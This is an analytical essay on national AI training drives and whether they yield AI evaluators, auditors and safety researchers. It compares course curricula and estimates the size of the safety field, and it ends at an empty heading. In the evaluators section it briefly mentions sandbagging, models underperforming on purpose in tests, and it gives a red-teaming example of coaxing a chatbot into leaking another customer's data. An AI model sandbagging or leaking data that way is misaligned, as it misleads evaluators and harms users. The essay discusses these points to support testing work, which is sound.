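# Do Mass AI Training Programs Produce Evaluators, Auditors and Safety Researchers?

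## National AI training drives and the small field that tests AI

A mass AI training program is a national or nationally backed drive to give AI training to hundreds of thousands of people or more. Several governments have started one since mid-2025, usually with technology companies that supply courses. These free, mostly short courses teach AI literacy, the basic knowledge a person needs to use AI tools and judge their answers. Far fewer people test what AI systems can do, check them against rules or standards, or study how to keep them from causing harm. Some of the millions who take a government course might go on to do this work, but the governments have mostly had other goals for the courses.

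### The training drives

The United Kingdom has set the largest target relative to its size. Ministers promised to train 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce, in the government press release *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* (28 January 2026). The earlier target was 7.5 million. According to the OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026), 2 million of the 10 million should come from small and medium-sized firms. The government called it the biggest targeted training program since Harold Wilson started the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. That comparison considers only the number of people. About 2 million people hold Open University degrees, which take years to earn, while some of the AI courses take under 20 minutes.

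India has the same headline number, a goal of one crore (10 million) citizens, but that is a much smaller share of its population of well over a billion. The goal appears in News On AIR's *Government Launches ‘YUVA AI for ALL’ Free National AI Learning Course* (2025), and PIB, the government's press office, repeated it in February 2026. The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has also set a nearer goal of 1 million learners within a year, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *YUVA AI for All a significant step towards democratising access to AI* (2026). At that pace, the full target would take a decade.

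According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians* (2026), Canada's federal government is spending $13 million on AI training and wants to reach up to a million post-secondary students, plus 50,000 schoolteachers by 2031. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) runs the courses. Amii's existing workforce program already had 61 member institutions with more than 900,000 students in total, so the government could nearly reach its student target by offering the courses only at those institutions.

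The numbers for other programs are less definite. The US Department of Labor launched a text-message course open to any worker with a phone, but announced no numerical target. Abu Dhabi's AiNative initiative is for citizens, residents and government employees, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026). The newspaper put the number of government employees at 20,000 in an editorial the next day, *AI works best when everyone is able to use it* (2026).

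Ireland's drive comes from FIT (Fastrack into Information Technology), a training organization outside government. FIT has promised to help 400,000 people gain AI skills by 2030, and describes the plan as in line with the national AI strategy. Kitson (2026), in *FIT to upskill 400,000 people in AI by 2030*, reported that FIT's online platforms now reach 10,000 to 15,000 users a year. They would need to reach about 100,000 a year to meet the target.

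| Place | Target | Launch | Sponsor | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 10 million workers by 2030 | June 2025; larger target January 2026 | Government with industry and public-sector partners | Make Britain the "fastest adopting AI country in the G7" | UK government |
| India | 10 million citizens | November 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and IT | Basic AI skills; ethical and inclusive adoption | News On AIR |
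| Canada | Up to 1 million students; 50,000 schoolteachers | September 2026 | Federal government, through Amii | Understand AI, use it and, for some, build with it | Canadian HR Reporter |
| United States | No number given | March 2026 | Department of Labor with Arist, an education technology company | Skills "to succeed in an AI-driven economy" | US Department of Labor |
| Abu Dhabi | 20,000 government employees, plus citizens and residents | October 2026 | The emirate | "Vital tech skills" | The National |
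| Ireland | 400,000 people by 2030 | October 2026 | FIT, with IBM, Accenture, Intel and Google resources | Skills for the jobs and wider benefits AI will create | Kitson |

The numerical targets add up to more than 21 million people.

### What the sponsors want

National AI training drives are mostly meant to get more people using AI and to help them get more work done with it. The British government is the most direct about this. It expects wider adoption to add up to £140 billion a year to output, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, described the task as "ensuring Britons can work with AI". Matt Prebble, head of the consultancy Accenture in the UK and Ireland, wrote of "a mission to drive AI adoption". Accenture is a founding partner of the British program, as are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce, all of which sell AI products or services.

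In India, Vaishnaw spoke first of citizens understanding AI and using it responsibly, then of small firms benefiting if they "use AI in daily work and increase their productivity". IndiaAI, the government mission behind the course, tells prospective learners that AI can help them "write smarter, learn faster, and work better".

The American course comes closest to persuasion. It is aimed at Americans who are skeptical of the technology, according to Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) quoted the course's promise to make AI feel like "a tool you actually want to use".

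Canada is a partial exception. The Government of Canada defines AI literacy broadly, to include understanding the technology, using it responsibly and, for those who want to go further, learning to build things with it. Its courses are meant to help people spot bias, misinformation and threats to privacy, which is a safety benefit for users. But the national strategy around the courses also aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. Amii (2026) presents literacy as a way to "prepare our workforce". At the launch, AI minister Evan Solomon promised that Canada would lead in AI education and skills training, according to BetaKit's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative*.

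Canada funds AI safety work separately from its literacy initiative. According to iNFOnews.ca, the strategy includes $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to monitor emerging risks and advance research, along with a "Canadian Trusted AI Certification" to help buyers identify trustworthy products. Someone will have to examine those products, but the literacy initiative has no stream for examiners; its three streams are for students, schoolteachers and the general public.

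Launch announcements are a weak guide to results. A government program meant to raise productivity could still start a few people toward safety work, much as an ordinary programming course starts some people toward computer security. But they would be a by-product, easy to miss if nobody planned for them or counted them.

### The people who test AI

A deployer is a person or organization that uses an existing AI system. A bank that offers its customers an AI chatbot is a deployer, and so is a self-employed bookkeeper who drafts letters with the same chatbot. The national courses are mainly for people like the bookkeeper.

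An evaluator designs or runs tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For the bank, a test might be a thousand questions about loans, each with a known right answer. To find weaknesses to report, a red-teamer tries to make the system fail or cause harm, for instance by talking the chatbot into revealing another customer's balance. An AI auditor checks the system, or the organization behind it, against stated criteria such as a law or a technical standard, and reports to others. Auditing is one part of AI assurance, the broader work of measuring and communicating whether people can trust AI systems.

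Safety researchers produce new knowledge about how to prevent harm from AI. They may well have developed the methods the evaluator uses, even if the bank never meets them. Some of them are alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue what its developers and users intend.

In practice the jobs overlap. A red-teamer who finds a new kind of attack and publishes it has done safety research, and an auditor may run an evaluator's tests. Unlike most deployers, people in all of these jobs need a way to find out how a system behaves across many cases, including ones an ordinary user would never try.

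### How many there are

The most detailed headcount of the AI safety field, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to one full-time job.

The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work and made an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety. The technical list has 67 active organizations with 604 full-time equivalents, and the non-technical list has 49 organizations with 500.

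Testing is a small part even of this field. The technical list puts each organization in one category, and only three fall under evaluations: the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, and two independent groups, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together, these organizations have 100 FTEs, and their main work is testing advanced AI. The total excludes evaluators at AI companies and universities. It also excludes staff at firms that sell AI audits, which the lists leave out.

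The total is probably too low. The compiler counted people at organizations with a safety label, so the list omits university researchers who work on safety outside those organizations. It also omits many Chinese groups. A staff member at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, put its technical team at about 18, while the list had 10. The compiler's estimates for earlier years have also risen between versions. A change of method explains part of the rise, but if the rest reflects people the compiler first missed, the true 2025 total could be 50% to 100% higher than the estimate.

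Conference papers also show that a headcount of safety organizations misses many people who publish on AI safety. A 2026 project used a language model to sort every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. It found 999 safety papers for 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The project could retrieve the full text of 954, and only 150 of those had a verified link to a known safety organization or funder. The search for links was incomplete, however, and writing one safety paper does not make someone a full-time safety researcher.

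Some other errors make the count too high. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where one staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

The number of safety staff at AI companies depends heavily on what counts as safety. The September list has 15 technical FTEs at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of that Bloomberg column, reports that Olson counted about 373 safety staff, roughly 200 of them at OpenAI, among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The OpenAI figure is about thirteen times the one in the September list. Hiring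 may explain a little of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions. Trust-and-safety moderators and policy staff may or may not be counted as safety staff, and the summary gives no rule for counting them.

As of spring 2026, there was no reliable headcount for the year. If the field kept growing at the rates in the September count, about 21% a year on the technical side and 30% on the non-technical side, it would reach nearly 1,400 FTEs by September 2026. The 21% is probably too low, because the compiler assumed that every organization had always been its present size, which overstates the field's early size.

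This uncertainty doesn't change the comparison much. Even if the safety field had 3,300 FTEs, three times the 2025 count, the training drives would aim to reach more than 6,000 people for each one.

A country needs far fewer people to test AI than to use it, so that ratio doesn't count against the drives. Even a very low success rate could matter a great deal. If one in 10,000 of Britain's 10 million trainees went on to evaluation, auditing or safety research, that would be 1,000 people, nearly as many as the entire 2025 count. The question is therefore what share of people trained in mass AI programs later do this work, and how many of them would have done so anyway.

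The answer affects who will check the AI systems that millions of people are learning to use. In mid-2025 only about one in six British businesses used AI, and the government wants that share to rise fast. Every firm, clinic or town hall that adopts AI adds a use that somebody ought to examine. If the drives increase adoption but don't train anyone to examine these uses, the same few people will have much more to check.

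## How to tell safety capacity from general AI skill

A person who finishes a national AI course may get better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes and still have no idea how to test the chatbot. A certificate doesn't distinguish these two abilities. It is more useful to look at what graduates do afterward and ask five questions:

1. Do they check single answers, or do they test the system?
2. Do they follow a method that others could repeat?
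3. Do they have the access the test needs?
4. Are they independent of whoever benefits from a good result?
5. Do they produce something others can use, such as a test suite, an audit report or a paper?

People who evaluate AI already use similar questions to judge each other's work. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, includes a checklist on the auditors' expertise, their methods, the documents and tools available to them, and whether the evaluated organization has paid them before.

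### Applying the questions

Suppose a bank's chatbot gets the interest rate wrong in 2% of its answers about loans. A customer who checks ten answers has about an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes. An evaluator who runs a thousand loan questions should find about 20, enough to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong and perhaps to see which loans it tends to get wrong. The customer may be as careful as the evaluator, but can't learn much about the system from ten answers.

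To repeat the evaluator's work, someone else would need the thousand questions, the right answers, the marking rule and the version of the chatbot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar standard for outside audits of leading AI companies. Auditors should record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning well enough for another auditor to reproduce the approach. They can also write down the criteria for success before they see any results, so that they don't adjust the criteria to fit. Brundage and colleagues also want loosely structured red-teaming, because it finds flaws that a fixed test misses. A red-teamer who improvises an attack can still write it down afterward, along with how often it worked and failed.

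The access a tester needs depends on the question. An ordinary account is enough to find wrong interest rates, but finding out what the underlying model would do if its safeguards failed requires a version without them. Records of real use can be just as hard to get. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Michigan, where the state auditor general's office asked for data on an automated system at the unemployment agency. The agency relied on an outside developer for the data and failed to supply complete, timely records, which hampered the audits. More training wouldn't have helped much, because these were professional auditors.

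Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger when AI companies choose and pay their own evaluators. How much independence a tester needs depends on who will rely on the result. An employee who helps a bank fix its chatbot mainly needs to be free to report bad news. A regulator or customer has good reason to want an outside tester, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider a company's internal audit department independent enough to reassure people outside the company.

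A finding also has to reach someone who can act on it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), researchers showed audit records to four e-commerce practitioners whose jobs involve evaluating AI, and the practitioners needed more information before they would act. The sample is tiny, but the problem is familiar in software testing, where developers often don't act on vague bug reports. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless organizations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused new ones.

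### What each role requires

Red teaming is probably the quickest kind of safety work to enter, at least for people who already know some computer science. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts for testing language models. All had a computer science background and 15 were PhD students, but one was an undergraduate and another was in high school. Six had about two years' experience, seven had one year, and many had started only a few months earlier. The researchers first invited the people whose datasets and papers had drawn the most attention, so the interviewees are successful red-teamers rather than typical beginners. Even so, a strong computer science student can apparently do useful work within months.

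Red-teamers need to know how models respond to prompts, which attacks have worked before and what would count as harm. They also need a way to search for failures, since nobody can try every possible prompt. Most of the interviewees judged their work by the share of attacks that succeeded and by how much ground the prompts covered. Several also wanted variety, because hundreds of prompts that differ by a few words are mostly redundant. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees studied only single exchanges, so they could miss failures that appear only over a longer conversation. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that company employees may have little training in the languages, cultures, history or law relevant to the harms they look for.

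Evaluators have to turn a vague worry into a measurement. To answer "Is this chatbot safe for people in debt?", they need a set of cases, a rule for marking the answers and an error rate. The resulting test may not measure what they intend, or it may be too unlike real use. The model's developers may have trained it on the test questions. Some models may perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators therefore need statistics and experimental design as well as programming, plus some knowledge of the field the system is used in, such as banking or medicine. They also need to recognize when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, a skill that Kalkar and colleagues would like independent examiners to test.

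The International Programme on AI Evaluation gives a rough idea of how long this takes to learn. The course takes 150 hours, more than 450 times as long as the shortest British courses. It is mostly online, with a week in Valencia, Spain, and students finish by designing and carrying out an evaluation in small teams. The program is for graduate students, researchers and professionals, not beginners, and it accepted 40 of more than 600 applicants, according to Safe and Trusted AI's *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, an account by one of those 40.

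Auditors need much of the same knowledge and also have to judge an organization. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the technical subjects an evaluator would need, then adds business processes, corporate governance, law and the effects of AI on society. Few people know all of that, so most audits need a team. If the team lacks some of the expertise, it should state how this limits its conclusions, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends. Much of an auditor's work is interviewing staff, comparing written policies with records of actual decisions, and rerunning a sample of the company's own tests to check the results.

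Auditors also need a standard to audit against. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals, so practicing auditors may use standards more often. Still, without an agreed standard or credential, it is hard to say how long an AI auditor's training should take, and proposals for accrediting auditors are at an early stage. An experienced financial auditor learning AI testing, or an AI researcher learning auditing, would probably need months of study and some supervised audits.

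Safety researchers probably take the longest to train. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The hardest skill to teach seemed to be "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

A newcomer can get an overview of technical safety research in about 30 hours, the length of an introductory course from the training organization BlueDot Impact. Someone who already knows Python and basic machine learning might then spend a month learning the main techniques for studying what happens inside a model, and a few more weeks on practice projects, before trying anything ambitious. Learning to work independently takes longer. Some of the organizations MATS Research interviewed found three-month fellowship projects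 too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who did well under close supervision. These times are rough. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which collected the available writing on the subject in April, found many gaps and sources that were outdated or unreliable.

### Five hard cases

Many jobs fall somewhere between using AI and testing it. The answers below are for typical versions of five of them.

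| Person | Tests the system? | Repeatable method? | Enough access? | Independent? | Usable product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker who catches a chatbot's invented statistic | No | No | Yes, for one answer | Usually | No |
| Data quality analyst | Tests the data, not the model | Yes | To the data | Rarely | Data report |
| Compliance officer who completes a risk form | No | Only for filling in the form | To documents | Rarely | Completed form |
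| Engineer who benchmarks an employer's own model | Yes | Usually | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contractor who writes hostile prompts to a script | Carries out part of a test | Yes, but the client designed it | Limited | Depends on the client | Prompts, for the client |

The office worker's check was useful and may have kept a false number out of a report, but it covered only one answer. If the worker asked the chatbot for fifty statistics, looked up each one and recorded how many were invented, that would be a small evaluation, and it would require only an ordinary account.

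Data quality analysts already do part of an evaluator's work. They search large collections of records for gaps, duplicates and wrong labels, usually by a method a colleague could repeat. They don't normally look at how a model behaves after training on those records. An analyst who found bad labels for one group of customers, then tested whether the model made more mistakes about that group, would be working as an evaluator.

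A risk form might include a question about whether anyone has tested the system for bias. If the compliance officer writes "yes" because the developer said so, nobody has checked the developer's claim. Kalkar and colleagues quote a description of this kind of work as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". The same officer would be doing part of an auditor's job if the employer let them demand the test results, have someone rerun a sample and refuse to sign.

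The engineer is an evaluator, and employing several of them probably makes a company safer. Their results can help the company decide whether to release a model, but can't by themselves give outsiders much confidence, because the employer benefits from a good score and can usually withhold a bad one.

Contractors are the hardest group to classify, and there may be a lot of them. Companies increasingly outsource red-teaming to data-work firms, often overseas, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*. A contractor's prompts may well expose a real weakness and so contribute to safety, but someone else has chosen the harms, written the method and decided what counts as a failure. It seems fair to count contractors as red-teamers if they can depart from the script and report what they find. Otherwise, the safety capacity belongs mainly to whoever designed the test.

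### When trained people are not yet capacity

Testing, method and work product are mostly about a person's skills. Graduates who meet these three conditions count toward a program's conversion rate, the share of participants who later do evaluation, audit or safety work. Access and independence usually come from a job, and a training course can't provide them. Safety capacity means skilled people and the jobs, access and independence they need.

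A program can train many more people than end up working as testers. Suppose the British program taught 1,000 people to test AI. If employers hired 200 of them, and only half of those could get access to the systems they needed to test, the country would have gained 100 working testers.

Jobs may be scarce even where there is money. The organizations MATS Research interviewed had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they hired people who needed little supervision. Training more beginners doesn't solve that shortage, and at first it may just lead to more rejected applications. Those who do get jobs may have little influence. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teams working on generative AI, found that the teams were consistently small and marginal within their organizations. Some red-teamers also leave. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes insecure employment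 and a risk to mental health from spending the day getting a model to produce harmful material.

*Expert Survey* (2025), a report on research priorities in AI reliability and security, points out that a shortage of safety research may partly reflect limited access to advanced systems. In that case, a government might get more research by persuading companies to waive fees for poorer research groups than by training more people. Serious audits are also too expensive for an individual. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even the most limited type of audit they describe, which takes a few weeks to a few months, could cost $300,000 to $600,000.

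Broad training could help most by adding independent evaluators. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and the evaluators they hire. Many of these people know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways, which Kalkar and colleagues fear could weaken their scrutiny. Many experts also own shares in the companies that need auditing. A national program could bring in people with none of these ties, if it trained them well enough to do the work.

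Training people before there are jobs for them can make sense. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large AI developers from 2028, and audit firms will need trained people to hire. But a program that trains people for future jobs can't be sure those jobs will appear, so it should count its graduates as capacity only when they start the work.

### The case for an alert public

A serious objection is that millions of people who notice and report AI errors are themselves a safety resource. Suppose a chatbot does something harmful once in a million conversations. A test of a thousand conversations has about a 0.1% chance of finding the problem, while ten million people who have one conversation each should run into it about ten times.

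Users also often find harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors have missed, according to *WeAudit* (2025), which describes a system for helping them do so. This is partly because experts have to imagine how people will use a system, and some problems appear only in use or are obvious only to the people they affect. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) discusses "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users notice something odd and get together to test it. *Global AI Governance* (2025) includes a well-known example, Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, among the cases where users exposed flaws and pressured a company to respond.

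This doesn't require much technical training either. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes earlier research in which young people identified potentially harmful biases in AI systems their peers had made. The need for alert users may also grow as AI products adapt to each person. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) warns that existing audits can miss harms caused by how a particular user interacts with a personalized system.

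An alert public still needs help from specialists. People who notice a rare failure but don't report it haven't made anyone safer. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for collecting individual reports in one place, because a single report can reveal a harm but usually isn't enough to act on. An evaluator then has to reproduce the failure and find out how common it is. Users also can't see some of the most important problems. If an AI system rejects a woman's job application, she can't tell from that one rejection whether the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

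So the two kinds of training support each other, and the five questions measure only one of them. A program judged by these questions gets no credit for making ten million users more alert, or for teaching a manager enough to turn down an unsafe product. Judging programs this way also undervalues people whose main expertise is in another field. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people who know the settings where an AI system will be used, which for some systems means people with disabilities or disability rights advocates. A nurse who joins a team testing a hospital chatbot may never design a test or write a report, but the team could miss a dangerous answer without her.

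## What the courses teach

The entry-level national courses teach people to use AI and, to varying degrees, to check its answers. Their published learning outcomes in England, the United States, India and Canada don't include testing an AI system. An 18-month English apprenticeship in AI and automation covers testing and some of an auditor's work, but it mainly prepares people to bring AI into their employer's business.

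### Reading a curriculum for safety content

Course descriptions are full of words like "responsible", "safe" and "evaluate", which can refer to very different skills. To find out whether a course teaches anyone to test AI, take each learning outcome (something a learner should know or be able to do by the end) and put it in one of four groups:

- using AI, such as getting a chatbot to draft a letter to a bank customer
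- checking one's own results, such as looking up the interest rate in that letter before sending it
- testing a system, such as asking the chatbot a thousand loan questions and counting the wrong answers
- governing AI's use, such as deciding whether staff may paste customers' account numbers into a chatbot

A learning outcome's object is more useful than its verb for classifying it. Canadian students learn to "critically evaluate AI outputs", which belongs under checking because they are judging individual answers. English apprentices learn about "testing and evaluating solutions" with test data, so they are judging a system, and that outcome belongs under testing. "Ethics" is usually about governing, and often only about how one person should behave.

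Explanations of how AI works could support any of the four groups, but I count them under using AI because these courses offer them as preparation for use. This makes the using-AI group look larger but doesn't change the count for testing. If an outcome mixes two groups, I put it in the one the learner mostly practices, or split the time between the two.

The last step is to count the hours spent on each outcome. Few providers publish this, so reviewers often have to estimate it from the number of lessons or videos. The exercises are also worth reading, because someone who has only watched a five-minute video on bias knows that bias exists but hasn't practiced finding it.

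### England's six foundation skills

Skills England, the British government's skills agency, sets the standard for AI Skills Boost, the government's free training. Its *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) lists six skills in three domains. Anyone who finishes an AI Skills Boost course covering all six gets a virtual badge to show employers.

| Skill | Official domain | Group | Reason |
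|---|---|---|---|
| Writing clear instructions for AI tools | Technical | Using | The aim is better answers |
| Using AI tools for routine tasks | Technical | Using | Examples are drafting messages and organizing information |
| Using simple software that automates work tasks | Non-technical | Using | The example is sending reminders |
| Adjusting how an AI tool works | Non-technical | Using | Mostly about better results, though it includes privacy and safety settings |
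| Understanding the risks and consequences of AI use | Responsible and ethical | Governing | Helps people decide when to rely on AI |
| Analyzing information using AI tools | Responsible and ethical | Checking | Includes checking answers for accuracy and spotting errors |

That makes four skills for using AI, one for checking, one for governing and none for testing.

The sixth skill is the hardest to classify. Its name suggests using AI, but I put it under checking because Skills England's explanation includes checking outputs and spotting errors, as well as recognizing patterns and trends. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), a blog post published on the day of the launch by the agency's chair, Phil Smith, gives a shorter list of the skills. Its nearest item is "using simple AI dashboards to interpret data trends", and no item mentions checking an AI tool's answers. If course writers followed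 Smith's list, the count would be five for using AI and none for checking.

The fifth skill could also go under checking, since a person who understands the risks will probably check more often. I put it under governing because it is about deciding when to use AI at all. The scale is very small, because workers set rules for themselves and not for a company or a product.

The benchmark sets no minimum hours for any skill. A company could spend most of a course on prompts, cover the risks in a few minutes and still include all six skills. It could also add a lesson on testing, because the benchmark is a minimum, but the badge would be the same, so it has little reason to make the course longer. The stated aim is for workers to use simple AI tools safely, effectively and responsibly, which doesn't require them to design tests.

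### The American text-message course

The US Department of Labor's course, "Make America AI-Ready", has seven daily lessons of about 10 minutes each. *Make America AI Ready*, a review by Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reproduces all seven lessons, so this course can be classified in more detail than the others.

The first two days explain what AI is. Learners read that it finds patterns and makes predictions, picks up human biases, and can confidently state false things. Day 3 introduces the prompt and compares it to a pizza order, where a vague order gets a vague result. On day 4, learners divide a prompt into a goal, some context and a description of the result they want. Day 5 covers five roles for AI, from drafting emails to comparing options before a decision. These five lessons take 50 minutes in total and mostly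 teach people how to use AI.

Day 6 teaches learners to check whether an AI's answer is accurate, complete, relevant to their goal, and sensible as a whole. It also teaches them to spot fake images by looking for signs such as strange hands and warped text, though these signs will help less as image generators improve.

Day 7 is split between checking AI output and governing its use. It teaches learners to verify an answer before acting on it, keep private information out of AI tools, and match their caution to the stakes. Meal planning needs little care, work emails need a review, and medical, legal or financial decisions always need verification. A company might start its own AI policy with a similar ranking, but here each person applies it alone.

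Splitting day 7 evenly gives 50 minutes on using AI, 15 on checking, five on governing and none on testing.

Sorting by whole lessons could miss a lot, so I also sorted the 21 quiz questions, one of which is a poll. Thirteen are about using AI, six about checking, two about governing and none about testing. Checking makes up 29% of the questions but only 21% of the minutes, because questions about wrong answers also appear in the earlier lessons. On the second day, for example, learners must explain why AI sometimes states false things with confidence.

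The daily exercises don't involve testing either. The closest exercise is on day 6, when learners ask a chatbot for the best restaurants in their area, improve the list over several messages and check the facts. A learner may discover that a recommended restaurant closed last year, but won't learn how often the chatbot recommends closed ones.

### What the Princeton reviewers thought of it

Castleman and colleagues liked much of the course. It reaches people by text message and requires no app or account. They praised it for repeatedly advising people to verify AI's answers, as well as images, video and audio, and for emphasizing human responsibility. In one quiz question, a coworker submits an AI-written report without reading it, and the report contains an invented statistic. The correct answer is that the coworker is responsible, not the AI tool or the company that made it.

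The reviewers' main complaint was about privacy. On the last day, learners read that they should never give AI tools their medical records, confidential work data or full income details. By then, the course had suggested pasting in a résumé, sharing monthly expenses and using AI to prepare questions for a doctor about symptoms. The reviewers also objected to prompts to upload a photo, document or voice recording on day 3 and to share an address on day 6.

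Some of these contradictions are stronger than others. Monthly expenses are close to the financial details that learners should keep private, but a symptom isn't a medical record, and the restaurant exercise calls for "your area", which needn't be an address. The reviewers didn't list a clash that seems worse to me. The day 5 exercise is to put a challenge from work into an AI tool and "add details", but the warning about confidential work data comes two days later, so a conscientious learner could break an employer's rules by doing the exercise.

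The reviewers recommend moving the privacy lesson earlier and explaining what could go wrong instead of listing things never to share. They admit there is no simple rule, because AI tools are often more useful when they have more information about the user.

They also found the quizzes too easy. One wrong answer is that AI "likes making things up to test you". The course gave the reviewers similar or identical information whether they answered correctly or not. A learner could therefore pass the questions on checking without being good at it.

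The biggest omission, for a course from a labor department, is how AI is changing work. The course presents AI only as a tool to make learners more productive. It largely skips how employers use AI to hire people, monitor their performance and decide whom to lay off. The reviewers want a follow-up course to cover these subjects and why people might call for regulation. They suggest asking learners how to find out whether a lender will use AI to assess their loan application.

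That question is closer to holding a company to account than anything in the current course, and this method would count it as governing. But none of the reviewers' suggestions for the follow-up course include testing a system, so the count for testing would probably stay at zero even if the department adopted them all.

### India's six modules

India's YUVA AI for ALL is longer and devotes more of its time to ethics as a subject. The government launched it as a 4.5-hour course, but IndiaAI's Coursera listing, *YUVA AI for ALL*, gives 9 hours, perhaps to allow for the 11 assignments. The listing also gives the number of videos in each module, which is the best available guide to how the time is divided.

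The first module has four videos on what AI is, how it developed, and its strengths and limits. The second has four videos on how the technology works and how to write prompts with a formula called CRAFT. In the third module's four videos, learners apply CRAFT to study and work. The fourth has two videos on AI as an aid to thinking and planning. *Yuva AI for All*, the course page on FutureSkills Prime, a government-backed training platform, describes planning projects, solving problems and making better decisions. The sixth module has three videos on trends, including AI agents that can book tickets or manage a schedule. These five modules, with 17 videos in total, belong in the category of using AI.

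The fifth module has three videos on ethics, which cover bias, privacy, transparency and accountability, introduce a set of principles called FAST, and describe the Indian government's policies and regulations. I classified the module as governing. If the videos are about equally long, the module takes roughly 40 minutes of the course's 4.5 hours, eight times as long as the American course spends on governing.

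No module is mainly about checking answers, though several may touch on it, since the descriptions of the first and fifth both mention evaluating AI. This count is based on summaries of whole modules, which could easily leave out a few minutes of checking. They would be less likely to leave out a proper testing exercise, because it would take longer.

Students, farmers, homemakers and business owners can take the course, which requires only curiosity and the ability to read and write. This wide audience limits how technical the course can be, but it could still include some testing. For example, a farmer could ask a chatbot twenty questions about a crop they know well and count the mistakes.

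### Canada's courses

Canada's student course takes three hours. An early description from Amii divides it into sections on AI literacy, responsible AI, and AI in the real world. Amii's *Being AI-ready starts here* lists three things students should be able to do afterward: discuss AI's abilities and limits in a job interview, use AI ethically and productively at work, and critically evaluate its outputs, which would help an employer reduce risks such as bias and misinformation. The first two outcomes concern using AI, and the third concerns checking it.

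Unlike the other three, the course also requires students to find and read the AI policies of their own institution and course. I count this as governing, although the students are following rules rather than writing them.

Amii doesn't publish how many minutes each part takes, but it names critical evaluation and prompting as the two core skills. So checking may well take up more of this course than of the American or Indian ones.

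| Course or standard | Unit | Using AI | Checking own results | Testing a system | Governing its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's benchmark (no set hours) | Skills | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| US course (about 70 minutes) | Minutes | 50 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Indian course (4.5 hours) | Videos | 17, or about 3 hours 50 minutes | 0 | 0 | 3, or about 40 minutes |
| Canadian student course (3 hours) | Outcomes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

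Someone else could reasonably move a few items between using, checking and governing. It would be much harder to move anything into testing.

Canada's version for the general public is shorter. AI minister Evan Solomon told BetaKit that it takes about 90 minutes (*Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*, 2026). It covers how AI works, where it is useful and what its risks are. Amii planned to launch it through community organizations on 4 December 2026 and use their feedback to shape an open version.

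Canadian colleges can also add material for particular professions. Amii's *Five AI Learning Resources Now in Development* (2025) describes packages for finance, technical communication, computational biology, early childhood education and nursing. All five are about applying AI. Nursing students, for instance, learn to use it safely to monitor patients and support clinical decisions. Knowing how nurses use AI could make them more useful to a team testing a hospital's AI system, but they would have to learn testing elsewhere.

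Longer programs don't necessarily teach testing. Amii also sells a 12-hour program for $139 a year, with four core courses. Two are on responsible AI and cover ethics, governance and risk, so governance gets far more attention than in the free courses. Testing doesn't appear in any of the four titles. Under the Government of Canada's plan for the free courses, people who want to go further learn to build with AI. The plan doesn't include teaching them to test what others have built.

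### Above the entry level

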